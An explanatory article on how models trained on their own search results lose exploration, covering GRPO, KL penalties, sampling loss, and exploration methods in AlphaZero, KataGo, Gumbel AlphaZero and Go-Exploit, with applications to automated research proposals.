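# Loss of exploration when a model is trained on its own search results

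## How a model that trains on its own search results can narrow

Some machine learning systems improve by training on the results of their own searches. A model generates candidate answers, a program or an experiment tests them, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the candidates that did well. The trained model then generates the candidates for the next search. Game-playing programs, theorem provers and language models for mathematics and code have all improved in this way. Several research groups have applied the method to AI research, with a language model proposing the experiments.

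Training a model on its own search results can narrow the range of approaches it tries. A search tests only the candidates that the model generates, and training shifts the model toward whatever earlier searches favored. After many rounds, the candidates may all follow one or two approaches, and later searches then don't test whether others would have done better. Researchers call this diversity collapse, mode collapse or entropy collapse, depending on what they measure.

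### The loop of proposing, searching and distilling

The *proposal policy* is the model that assigns probabilities to candidates. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.) *Search* is any process that tries several candidates and finds out which are better, such as looking ahead through the moves of a game, running a checker on a hundred sampled answers, or doing a batch of experiments. *Distillation* trains the policy to produce directly what the search selected.

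*Expert iteration* repeats the two steps, so each search starts from the policy trained in the last round. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name in work on the board game Hex. The "expert" is a slow but strong tree search. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate the expert's moves and then guides the next tree search, which makes the expert stronger. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used much the same loop that year, and some later work credits the idea to DeepMind.

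*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) describes the training loop in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. A network proposes moves by giving each one a probability, the search plays out many lines of moves, and the number of visits to each move becomes the network's training target. The search also gives each move an exploration bonus proportional to the network's probability for it. A move that the network rates near zero therefore gets few visits, and the network then trains on that low count. To counter this, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search.

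In formal mathematics, a proposal is one step of a proof. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used the proof assistant Lean, where each step is a command called a tactic. Tactics can contain arbitrary mathematical expressions, so there are infinitely many, and a language model has to sample them. Eight rounds of proof search and retraining raised the share of held-out theorems that the model proved in one attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. Each round retrained the same base model on all the successful proofs so far, with duplicates removed. Removing duplicates probably helps keep the model's proposals varied, since a step that appears in a hundred proofs counts only once.

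In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model receives working code for an AI research problem and proposes an improvement in a few sentences of English. An automated executor writes the code for the change and runs it. The reward is the measured result, or zero if the code fails.

Two such ideas can share no words and still use the same approach, so it makes sense to count *directions*, or groups of proposals that share an underlying method. *REI* (2026) uses five directions for proposals to speed up model training: systems code, optimizer, architecture, attention and loss function.

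### Entropy, pass@k and maximum reward

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

A policy that always makes the same choice has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads evenly over five options has 2.32 bits. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats a collapse in entropy as a sign of diversity collapse. The result depends on what the options are. Most training code computes entropy over tokens, the word fragments a language model emits, and token entropy can stay high even when every proposal follows the same direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) therefore computes entropy over method families.

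Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing *n* samples, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

If one of four samples is correct, one sample picked at random has a 25% chance of being correct (pass@1), and two have a 50% chance of including the correct one (pass@2). The code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each, and repeated sampling with a version of Codex solved 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

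Pass@k suits answers that are either right or wrong. When proposals get graded scores, the equivalent comparison is between a batch's average reward and its maximum. For example, four proposals that score 6, 6, 6 and 6 have a higher average than four that score 1, 1, 2 and 9, but the second batch contains the best proposal.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Many of the language-model experiments on narrowing use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the others:

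$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

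The KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before training. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Take a reference that splits evenly between two answers and a trained policy that splits 90 to 10. The sum comes to 0.37, and at *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04 the policy forfeits about 0.015 of reward.

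*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term that favors options already likely under the reference. It also proves that the policy that maximizes the objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$, so every option keeps some probability if the reference gave it any. That probability can be very small, because at a $\beta$ of 0.04, a wrong answer's weight falls by a factor of about 72 billion relative to a correct one's.

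Papers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity keeps declining without the penalty, but that keeping it sacrifices some training accuracy. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration. Both positions make sense, because the penalty protects alternatives the reference model already had but also discourages outputs the reference rarely produced. The protection is weaker in an iterated loop, at least when training follows *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant, which resets the reference to the current policy at the start of every round. The penalty then limits how quickly the policy drifts, but not how far it can drift over many rounds.

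### Selection in a five-direction example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a policy can lose breadth. Suppose a policy proposes ways to speed up training, and its proposals fall into the five directions that *REI* uses. The policy hardly ever makes proposals about systems code, even though these succeed 90% of the time and all others succeed 50% of the time.

| Direction | Success rate | Starting share | Share after exact training on successes | Share after squaring |
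|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 50% | 60% | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| Architecture | 50% | 25% | 24.8% | 14.4% |
| Attention | 50% | 10% | 9.9% | 2.3% |
| Loss function | 50% | 4% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Systems code | 90% | 1% | 1.8% | 0.02% |

*Selection* is the tendency of training to copy more of what scores higher. Suppose the policy could make unlimited proposals and then match each category's share of its proposals to that category's share of the successes. Overall, 50.4% of proposals succeed. Successful systems code proposals make up 0.9% of all proposals, so the share of systems code rises from 1.0% to about 1.8% (0.9/50.4). If this step is repeated, systems code passes half of all proposals in the eighth round and reaches 99.9% by the twentieth.

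So selection narrows a policy toward whatever scores best on the test. That is appropriate here, but it would be a mistake if the test were faulty, or if a direction with poor early results needed several rounds of work before it succeeded. Selection changes nothing among the four directions with equal success rates.

### Sampling loss

A real search makes a limited number of proposals, and training cannot copy what the search never sampled, however good it is. This is *sampling loss*. With 64 proposals per round, the chance that none concerns systems code is $0.99^{64}$, or 53%. Because some systems proposals fail, the chance of having no successful one to copy is 56%. In that case, a policy that exactly matched its shares to the sampled successes would drop systems code to zero and never propose it again. The expected share after one round is still 1.8%, but that average combines a 56%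 chance of zero with a 44% chance of a share averaging about 4%.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) isolates the effect in a simulation. The simulated policy chose among 300 possible responses, including two groups of 20 correct responses each. The two groups began with equal probability and earned equal reward. Their probabilities still diverged under GRPO-style training, and the gap was generally larger when each step sampled fewer responses.

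Another experiment counted a group as under-sampled once the policy was expected to produce less than one example of it per step. In 832 of 900 runs (92.4%), a group became under-sampled within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6% of those recovered during the next 200. In the five-direction example, systems code starts below that threshold, with an expected 0.64 proposals per round.

A larger sample helps eventually, though a slightly larger one can make matters worse. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that a group of $N$ samples contains both successes and failures, so that GRPO learns from it, and yet misses a particular rare kind of success:

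$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall success rate and $\tau$ is the probability of sampling the rare success. With the example's values, 0.504 and 0.009, the chance is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 56% for groups of 64 and 1% for groups of 512. The model often learns nothing from very small groups, so they do little damage. Very large groups nearly always include the rare success. Groups of intermediate size are common because larger ones take more computation, and the model often learns from them without seeing the rare success. Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models, where groups of 8 gave better pass@1 but worse pass@256 than groups of 2.

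The losses are easy to miss because overall accuracy keeps rising. In a simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total probability of correct options grew at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them. This happens because, when a batch earns positive reward on balance, the update lowers the score of every unsampled option, including the correct ones, and shifts that score to the sampled correct options.

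Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. When a model is trained with a KL penalty, a correct answer has a better chance of gaining probability if it was more likely before training. They call this selection bias, though it comes from sampling, because unlikely answers often aren't sampled and so don't enter the training data.

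Simulations of this sort treat each option as a separate entry in a table. A neural network shares its parameters across options, so the probability of an unsampled answer can rise or fall along with the probabilities of similar answers that were sampled. This could reduce sampling loss for small variations on a popular method, but it helps less with an approach unlike anything else the policy proposes.

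### Sharpening

Narrowing can also happen without sampling error or differences in quality, if the training target is more peaked than the policy that produced it. Suppose each step squares the five shares and rescales them to add up to one. The optimizer direction's share rises from 60% to 83% after one step and 97% after two, and entropy falls from 1.53 bits to 0.78 after the first. The first squaring divides the ratio of systems code to the optimizer direction by 60, while selection multiplies it by only 1.8.

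Squaring is a realistic operation, because sampling from a language model at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the options the model is choosing among. Temperature is a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is above 1 and exaggerates their differences when it is below 1. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines *sharpening* as any process that tilts a model toward the responses it is already most confident in. By that definition, low-temperature sampling is a temporary, approximate form of sharpening, and training a model on its own most confident responses makes the tilt permanent. Sharpening can be worth doing because a model's confidence often matches the quality of its responses. In the five-direction example it doesn't, so squaring nearly eliminates the best direction.

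Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary reward maximization sharpens a policy even when nobody has chosen a peaked target. They analyze idealized training with exact averages in place of samples. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$ they obtain

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j ,$$

where $a$ is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update. Two equally good outcomes with probabilities of 60% and 4%, each 0.3 above average, receive updates of 0.18 and 0.012, so the common one pulls further ahead. The effect needs some worse outcomes in the mix. If every reward were equal, every $a$ would be zero and the shares would stay put.

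Sinha and colleagues' result is compatible with the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, under which two equally rewarded answers keep exactly the ratio they had in the reference model. Their result describes the path of training on reward alone, whereas the formula gives the end point of training with a penalty, assuming exact averages and enough time to get there. Li and colleagues start from that formula and attribute the collapse to sampling. Actual runs have small samples, weak penalties or none, and a limited number of steps, so both mechanisms probably operate.

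### When narrowing is a loss

Narrowing is much of the purpose of training a model that answers users' questions. The user sees one answer, so probability given to weaker alternatives is wasted. *DeepSeekMath* found early on that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not improve pass@k. The trained model gave correct answers more reliably, which is a real improvement for a deployed product, but it did not solve problems that had been out of its reach.

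The best amount of spread depends on the number of tries and on the task. When Chen and colleagues tuned the temperature of a code model, 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. Gai and colleagues found that rewarding entropy helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of math problems with few valid solutions. Penalizing entropy had the opposite effects.

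In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out that standard reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy with high average reward, whereas a search for a new record uses the policy only to find one excellent solution, however many bad ones it also produces. Training for average reward can push the policy toward safe proposals and away from risky ones that might set the record. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a case in which training improved the average research idea but not the best one.

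In the five-direction example, squaring the shares lowers the success rate of a single proposal only from 50.4% to 50.0%, a change that few accuracy benchmarks would detect. But it also lowers the chance that a round of 64 proposals includes at least one in systems code, from 47% to 1.5%.

A missing solution isn't always a sign of lost exploration. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a policy that never starts down a valid path from one that starts and then goes wrong. Similarly, a research direction may be missing from the results because the policy didn't propose it or because the code for it kept failing. A better executor fixes the code failures but doesn't bring back a direction that the policy has stopped proposing.

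## AlphaZero and its successors: random noise added to the search

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal, so a program can give a random boost to legal moves that its proposal policy has stopped favoring. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) did this during training. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, kept the method and adjusted the noise to each game. Later programs explored in other ways, or filtered the exploration out of the network's training data.

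### How the search chooses moves

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, called the move's prior, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The network starts with random weights and trains only on games that the program plays against itself.

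Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position, the root of the search tree, and at each step follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

This is the PUCT rule. $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, $P$ is the move's prior, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into the $Q$ of every move along the path.

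The visit counts at the root, which become the network's training target, also determine which move the program plays. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that its games reach varied positions. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

Without further exploration, the search may never visit a move with a very low prior. Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 0.001, and the best-looking move has an average value of 0.1. AlphaGo Zero starts every unvisited move at a value of 0. With $c$ at 1.1, the setting in the later Go program KataGo, the unlikely move's bonus is only 0.044 after 1,600 simulations (1.1 × 0.001 × √1,600). Its score stays below the best move's, so the search never visits it and its training target is zero.

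### Root noise

To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero changes the priors at the root before each search in a training game:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a , \qquad \eta \sim \text{Dir}(0.03), \quad \varepsilon = 0.25 .$$

Here $p_a$ is the network's own probability for the move and $\eta_a$ is the move's share of the noise. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, 0.03 in this case, controls how evenly the noise is divided among the moves, with low values giving nearly all of it to a few moves.

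If the move with a prior of 0.001 draws 0.2 of the noise, its new prior is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.051, and the search tries it within the first few dozen simulations. Suppose the best-looking move has a prior of 0.6 and its value stays at 0.1. If the unlikely move has a value of −0.1, its exploration bonus no longer makes up for the lower value after about nine visits. If it has a value of 0.3, it gets well over 1,000 of the 1,600 visits, and the network then trains on a target that gives most of the probability to a move to which it had given a probability of 0.1%. A single lucky draw of noise can therefore reverse many rounds of narrowing, provided that one search is enough to reveal the move's value.

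The noise is the only search setting that AlphaZero changes from game to game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) sets the concentration to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and an empty Go board has 362 (including the pass), so the number of moves times the concentration is close to 11 in both games. Each draw therefore falls mainly on about nine moves in chess and about 12 in Go (taking the inverse of the expected sum of squared shares as the effective number of moves). If Go used the chess setting of 0.3, the noise would spread over about 84 moves and typically add only 0.3 percentage points to the prior of each, so the search would be spread across too many moves to explore any of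 them in depth.

Concentrated noise also means that any particular move rarely receives much of it. On an empty Go board, a given move gets at least 20% of the noise in about one search in 1,000. That is frequent enough for positions that recur in many games, since AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go. But a middle-game position may occur only once, and there the program depends on the network to generalize from similar positions.

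Silver and colleagues found that the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played most often kept changing during training. At 10 hours it favored a weak corner move, at 47 hours a sequence that human professionals also use, and later a variation that had been unknown in professional play. In chess, AlphaZero found the 12 most common human openings during training and played each of them frequently. Neither paper reports a run without the noise, so it is unclear how much of this variety came from the noise, from sampled opening moves, or from the search itself.

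### Limits of root noise

Most legal moves in most positions are bad, so most of the noise goes to bad moves. Visits to these moves take computing time and also enter the training target. This hardly matters in a long search, because the number of visits PUCT gives a bad move grows roughly with the square root of the search's length. The move's share of the target therefore roughly halves when the search is four times as long.

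The distortion is much larger in a short search because there are few evaluations to separate good moves from bad ones. The visit counts therefore stay close to the priors, each of which is one-quarter noise. In *BRExIt*, Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) trained Connect Four programs with 50 simulations per move, so a single visit made up 2% of the target. They left out the noise because it would have made the search's output too random. Their programs still explored by sampling the first 10 moves of each game.

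Even when noise leads the search to try a good move, the search may abandon it too early. In informal tests, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observed that the first evaluation of such a move was sometimes negative, and PUCT then stopped visiting it before deeper search could correct the mistake.

Root noise also affects only the first move of each simulation. Deeper in the tree, the search follows the network's priors. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, added occasional random choices to the search to help it escape local optima, and report that this made a chess program stronger. They tested it with networks that had already finished training, so the result does not show whether the change keeps the policy broad during training.

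### KataGo: keeping exploration out of the training target

Wu built KataGo, an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's training loop but uses much less computation. It uses the same noise formula and sets the concentration for each move to 10.83 divided by the number of legal moves, so the concentrations add up to 10.83 on a board of any size. KataGo treats moves favored by the noise differently from AlphaZero, both during and after the search.

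During the search, KataGo guarantees a minimum number of visits to every root move that has received at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{k\,P(a)\,\textstyle\sum_b N(b)} , \qquad k = 2 .$$

For the move with a noisy prior of 0.051, the minimum is about eight visits in a search of 600 (the square root of 2 × 0.051 × 600), so the search returns to the move even if its first evaluation is poor. Because the minimum grows only with the square root of the search length, forced visits to a bad move make up a smaller share of a longer search.

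Forced visits alone would put even more bad moves into the training target, so KataGo removes these visits afterwards in a step called policy target pruning. It finds the most visited move and subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ visits from each of the others. Subtracting visits raises a move's PUCT score, because the bonus is larger when $N$ is small, and KataGo stops before the score would reach that of the most visited move. The remaining visits are ones the ordinary rule would have made anyway. Finally, any move left with only one visit is removed from the target.

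A bad move promoted by the noise thus disappears from the training data, while a good one keeps its visits. The method separates how widely the search looks from how widely the network spreads its probability, which AlphaZero ties together. Wu points out that there is no reason to expect the same spread to be best for both. KataGo's network concentrates its probability more narrowly as a result, putting less on bad moves near the edges of the board. This is less dangerous than in AlphaZero, because the noise and the forced visits still make the search try unlikely moves.

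KataGo also uses noise in only some of its searches. On a quarter of the turns, it runs a full search of 600 simulations (later 1,000) with noise and records the result for training the policy. On the other turns, it runs a fast search of 100 (later 200) without noise and doesn't record the result. Most moves in a training game therefore come from searches without noise, so the game's outcome is better evidence of a position's value.

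Wu measured each technique by removing it from a training run of about two days and comparing Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The full program reached 1329. Without the mix of full and fast searches, the program reached 1242 and needed 1.37 times as much training as the full program to reach the same rating. Without forced visits and pruning, it reached 1276 and needed about 1.25 times as much training. That 53-point gap means the full program would win about 58% of games against the version without them. Wu removed forced visits and pruning together, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from exploring more or from cleaner targets. Their benefit was small early in the run and larger later, as one would expect if exploration matters more once the policy has narrowed.

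### Gumbel AlphaZero: learning from few visits

Pruning cleans up the visit counts, but they are still used as a measure of quality. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero's update, which relies on these counts, can make the policy worse when the search doesn't visit every move at the root, even if all the evaluations are correct.

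Their example has three moves with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are worth 0 and the third is worth 1. Sampling a move from the priors earns 0.2 on average. If the program instead has two simulations, uses them on the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it never evaluates the third move and earns 0. The search has made the program weaker, and a network trained on the result would learn to stop playing the only good move.

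Root noise would sometimes bring in the third move, but it offers no guarantee. If the policy is already the best possible, noise can only make it worse. Danihelka and colleagues' alternative, Gumbel AlphaZero, samples moves from the policy without repeats. It adds an independent random number $g(a)$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's prior. The move with the highest sum is an exact random draw from the policy, and the $n$ highest sums give $n$ different moves. The program evaluates these and plays the one with the highest

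$$g(a) + \log p_a + \sigma(q(a)) ,$$

where $q(a)$ is the measured value of the move and $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

Averaged over the random numbers, the program does at least as well as its policy, provided that the values are correct. Without the last term, the formula would select an ordinary draw from the policy. Adding a term that increases with the value can change the selection only to a move that is at least as good. In the three-move example, two draws without repeats include the third move 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ gives enough weight to the values, the program earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the policy and 0 for the two most probable moves.

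When there are enough simulations to visit moves more than once, the program divides the simulations among the moves by sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it runs four phases of 50 simulations and drops the worse half of the moves after each phase. Each move gets about three visits before the first cut, even if the network puts 99.99% of its probability on one move, because sampling without repeats always brings in 15 others.

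The training target changes too. As *MiniZero* (2023) explains, visit counts can't serve as the target when the search samples so few moves. Gumbel AlphaZero builds its target from values instead:

$$\pi'(a) \propto p_a\, e^{\sigma(\hat q(a))} .$$

$\hat q(a)$ is a move's measured value if the search visited it, and otherwise an estimate of what the current policy earns on average. An unvisited move is therefore treated as average, and its probability changes only because the probabilities of the visited moves change. In the three-move example, suppose the search has visited only the first two moves, both are worth 0, and the average is correctly estimated at 0.2. With $\sigma(q) = 5q$, the target gives the third move a probability of 40%, double its prior, whereas a target based on visit counts would give it zero.

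This directly addresses sampling loss, because a lack of visits no longer lowers a move's probability as it does in AlphaZero. In Gumbel AlphaZero, the probability can fall only if the move's measured value is low or other moves have better results.

Danihelka and colleagues ran most of their experiments with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did at least as well as ordinary MuZero, so its advantage lies mainly in short searches. With 200 simulations, learning was slower when the search sampled only four different moves at the root.

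The guarantee applies to average performance, so the program can still miss rare moves. A move with a prior of 0.001 gets into a sample of 16 in about 1.6% of searches, or somewhat more if the other priors are concentrated. In the experiments, both versions of MuZero learned better with some additional exploration, when they chose their training moves in proportion to visit counts instead of always playing the top move. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) put Dirichlet noise back into Gumbel MuZero, along with other exploratory play, and the combination improved the program's decisions in tic-tac-toe, a very small game. The paper uses examples to explain how the noise helped, without a significance test.

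The method is still in use. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) applies it to a puzzle game. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies policy-improvement rules for chess and 9×9 Go, describes it as a modern variant of the search.

### Go-Exploit: starting from varied positions

AlphaZero, KataGo and Gumbel AlphaZero start most or all of their training games at or near the opening position. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) argues that this leaves late positions underexplored. A game often ends before it reaches unfamiliar positions, and AlphaZero samples its moves only near the start. Choosing moves more randomly would reach more positions, but the program would then learn from weaker play.

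Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions. Each training game starts either from the normal opening or from a position drawn at random from the archive, and continues as in AlphaZero. They tried four kinds of archive, two containing positions that had occurred in training games and two containing positions that the search had only considered. The latter two let the program practice positions that its own play would have avoided.

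They trained each version 30 times on Connect Four and on 9×9 Go, after tuning the settings for each version separately. The table shows how often Go-Exploit beat AlphaZero after the same number of learning steps.

| Positions in the archive | Connect Four, step 600 | 9×9 Go, step 300 | 9×9 Go, step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions played | 64.3% | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Recent positions played | 59.3% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
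| Sample of all positions searched | 60.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Recent positions searched | 63.2% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game. In Connect Four, the number of distinct positions that AlphaZero reached began to fall at move 10, when it stopped sampling its moves. Go-Exploit also predicted results better. Its average squared error on positions from complete 9×9 games was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero had trained only on complete games.

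Go-Exploit's gain could come from better exploration, from having more finished games to learn from, or both. Games that start halfway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per learning step, and each one provides another independent result. The experiments don't separate the two effects. Go-Exploit's lead on 9×9 Go also shrank as training continued, and both programs ended up with similar win rates against a fixed reference opponent. On that board, the archive seems to have sped up learning without much improving the program's final strength.

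The tuning gives some idea of how much noise is useful when starting positions vary. AlphaZero did best with a noise weight of 0.25 in Connect Four and 0.1 in 9×9 Go. Most versions of Go-Exploit did best with the same weight as AlphaZero but fewer sampled moves, and one did best with less noise in Connect Four. Trudeau and Bowling also tested KataGo's own ways of varying its games, which include random openings and occasional branches from earlier positions. In Connect Four, these helped AlphaZero a little, but much less than the archive did. Adding KataGo's forced visits and pruning to Go-Exploit helped further, which suggests that varied starting positions and exploration at the root help in different ways.

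### What self-play still missed

Even with noise, forced visits and varied openings, KataGo had a serious blind spot. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) targeted it because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single GPU and could compete with top professionals without any search. The researchers trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

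The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human players learned to use this strategy without help from a computer, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

Such positions were probably rare in KataGo's training games, since neither side had a reason to aim for them. Root noise is poorly suited to finding them because it tests one unusual move at a time. If a particular move gets a large boost in one search out of 1,000, a plan that needs three particular moves would get all three boosts about once in a billion games. Noise can still lead to such a plan gradually if each step looks good on its own, since training then makes the first step more common, but it is unlikely to when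 the benefit appears only at the end.

Training on the known attack doesn't solve the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. One added hand-made positions of this type to the training data, one alternated between training new attackers and training the defender against them, and one replaced the network with a different architecture. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy. Adding examples of a strategy missing from the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that a network learns the general idea behind them.

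Another approach is to train a varied group of players. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained a team of AlphaZero chess players within a single network. An input label selects the player, and the training objective rewards the players for behaving differently from one another. The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. Different players were good at different openings, and choosing the right player for each opening gained 50 Elo points.

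The gain of 50 points is modest, equivalent to winning about 57% of games, while doubling the number of solved puzzles is a large improvement. On a puzzle, the team gets several different attempts and needs only one success, much as in pass@k. Deliberate variety therefore helps most when the aim is to find one good answer among many tries. Unlike root noise, it also lasts for a whole game, so a player can follow an unusual plan through many moves.

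### Applying the noise to research proposals

Root noise works just as well for research ideas when there is a short list of directions. In the five-direction example, systems code makes up 1% of proposals, and a round of 64 has a 53% chance of including none. Mixing in 25% uniform noise raises its share to 5.75% (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20%). The chance of a round with none falls to $0.9425^{64}$, or about 2%, and a typical round includes three or four systems proposals.

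The noise is much less effective when the list is long. Suppose there are 10,000 possible directions and the policy has stopped proposing most of them. The noise gives each direction a share of 0.0025%, so a particular direction that the policy no longer proposes has only a 0.16% chance of appearing in a round of 64. It would take more than 430 rounds to have an even chance of trying that direction once. Drawing the noise from a Dirichlet distribution wouldn't help, because the average share would stay the same.

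Free text doesn't come with a list of options. A language model writes a proposal token by token, so the obvious place to add noise is the token probabilities. But if each token had a 25% chance of being replaced with a random one from the vocabulary, only about one 40-token proposal in 100,000 would remain intact ($0.75^{40}$). A higher sampling temperature keeps the text readable, but it acts on each choice of word, so it may vary the wording without changing the proposed method.

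One way around this is to draw a research direction at random from a written list and ask the model for a proposal within it. This recreates the conditions under which noise works in Go, except that the list may not include the best direction, because it can't contain one that nobody has thought of. In Go, the best move is always among the legal moves.

The other obstacle is that a research experiment takes far longer than a search simulation. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of Go in 200 milliseconds, which is about 14 million in the time an hour-long experiment takes. At that speed, wasting most of the noise on bad moves is acceptable. In a round of 64 research proposals, 25% noise means 16 experiments on randomly chosen directions, and most of these would probably fail.

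A single experiment may also not be enough to judge a research direction. KataGo needed forced visits because good moves sometimes looked bad at first, and a new research method can look bad because of a bug or a poorly chosen setting. KataGo would give the move in the earlier example about eight visits. Giving each of the 16 random proposals eight trials would take 128 experiments, twice as many as in the whole round.

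Changing the training target requires no additional experiments. A research policy could treat an untried direction as average, as Gumbel AlphaZero does with untried moves, but this requires a reasonable estimate of what the average proposal achieves. GRPO can instead lower the probability of options that a batch happened to leave out, as in Plyusov and colleagues' simulations.

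## Language models trained repeatedly on their own output

Researchers have studied two ways of repeatedly training a language model on its own output. In one, a program checks the model's solutions and the model trains on those that pass. In the other, the model trains on its own text without any check for correctness. Both can reduce the variety of a model's output, though the first has also improved performance.

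### Early results with checked solutions

Polu and colleagues tested whether retraining a theorem prover helps in ways that extra search does not. They compared their usual loop, which alternates search and retraining, with one in which the first model did all the searching and was never retrained. The loop with retraining proved more held-out theorems, even after they adjusted for the computing time spent on retraining. With 64 attempts per theorem, the share proved rose from 72.0% for the first model to 75.8% for the last, so retraining did more than help the model find proofs sooner for theorems it could already prove.

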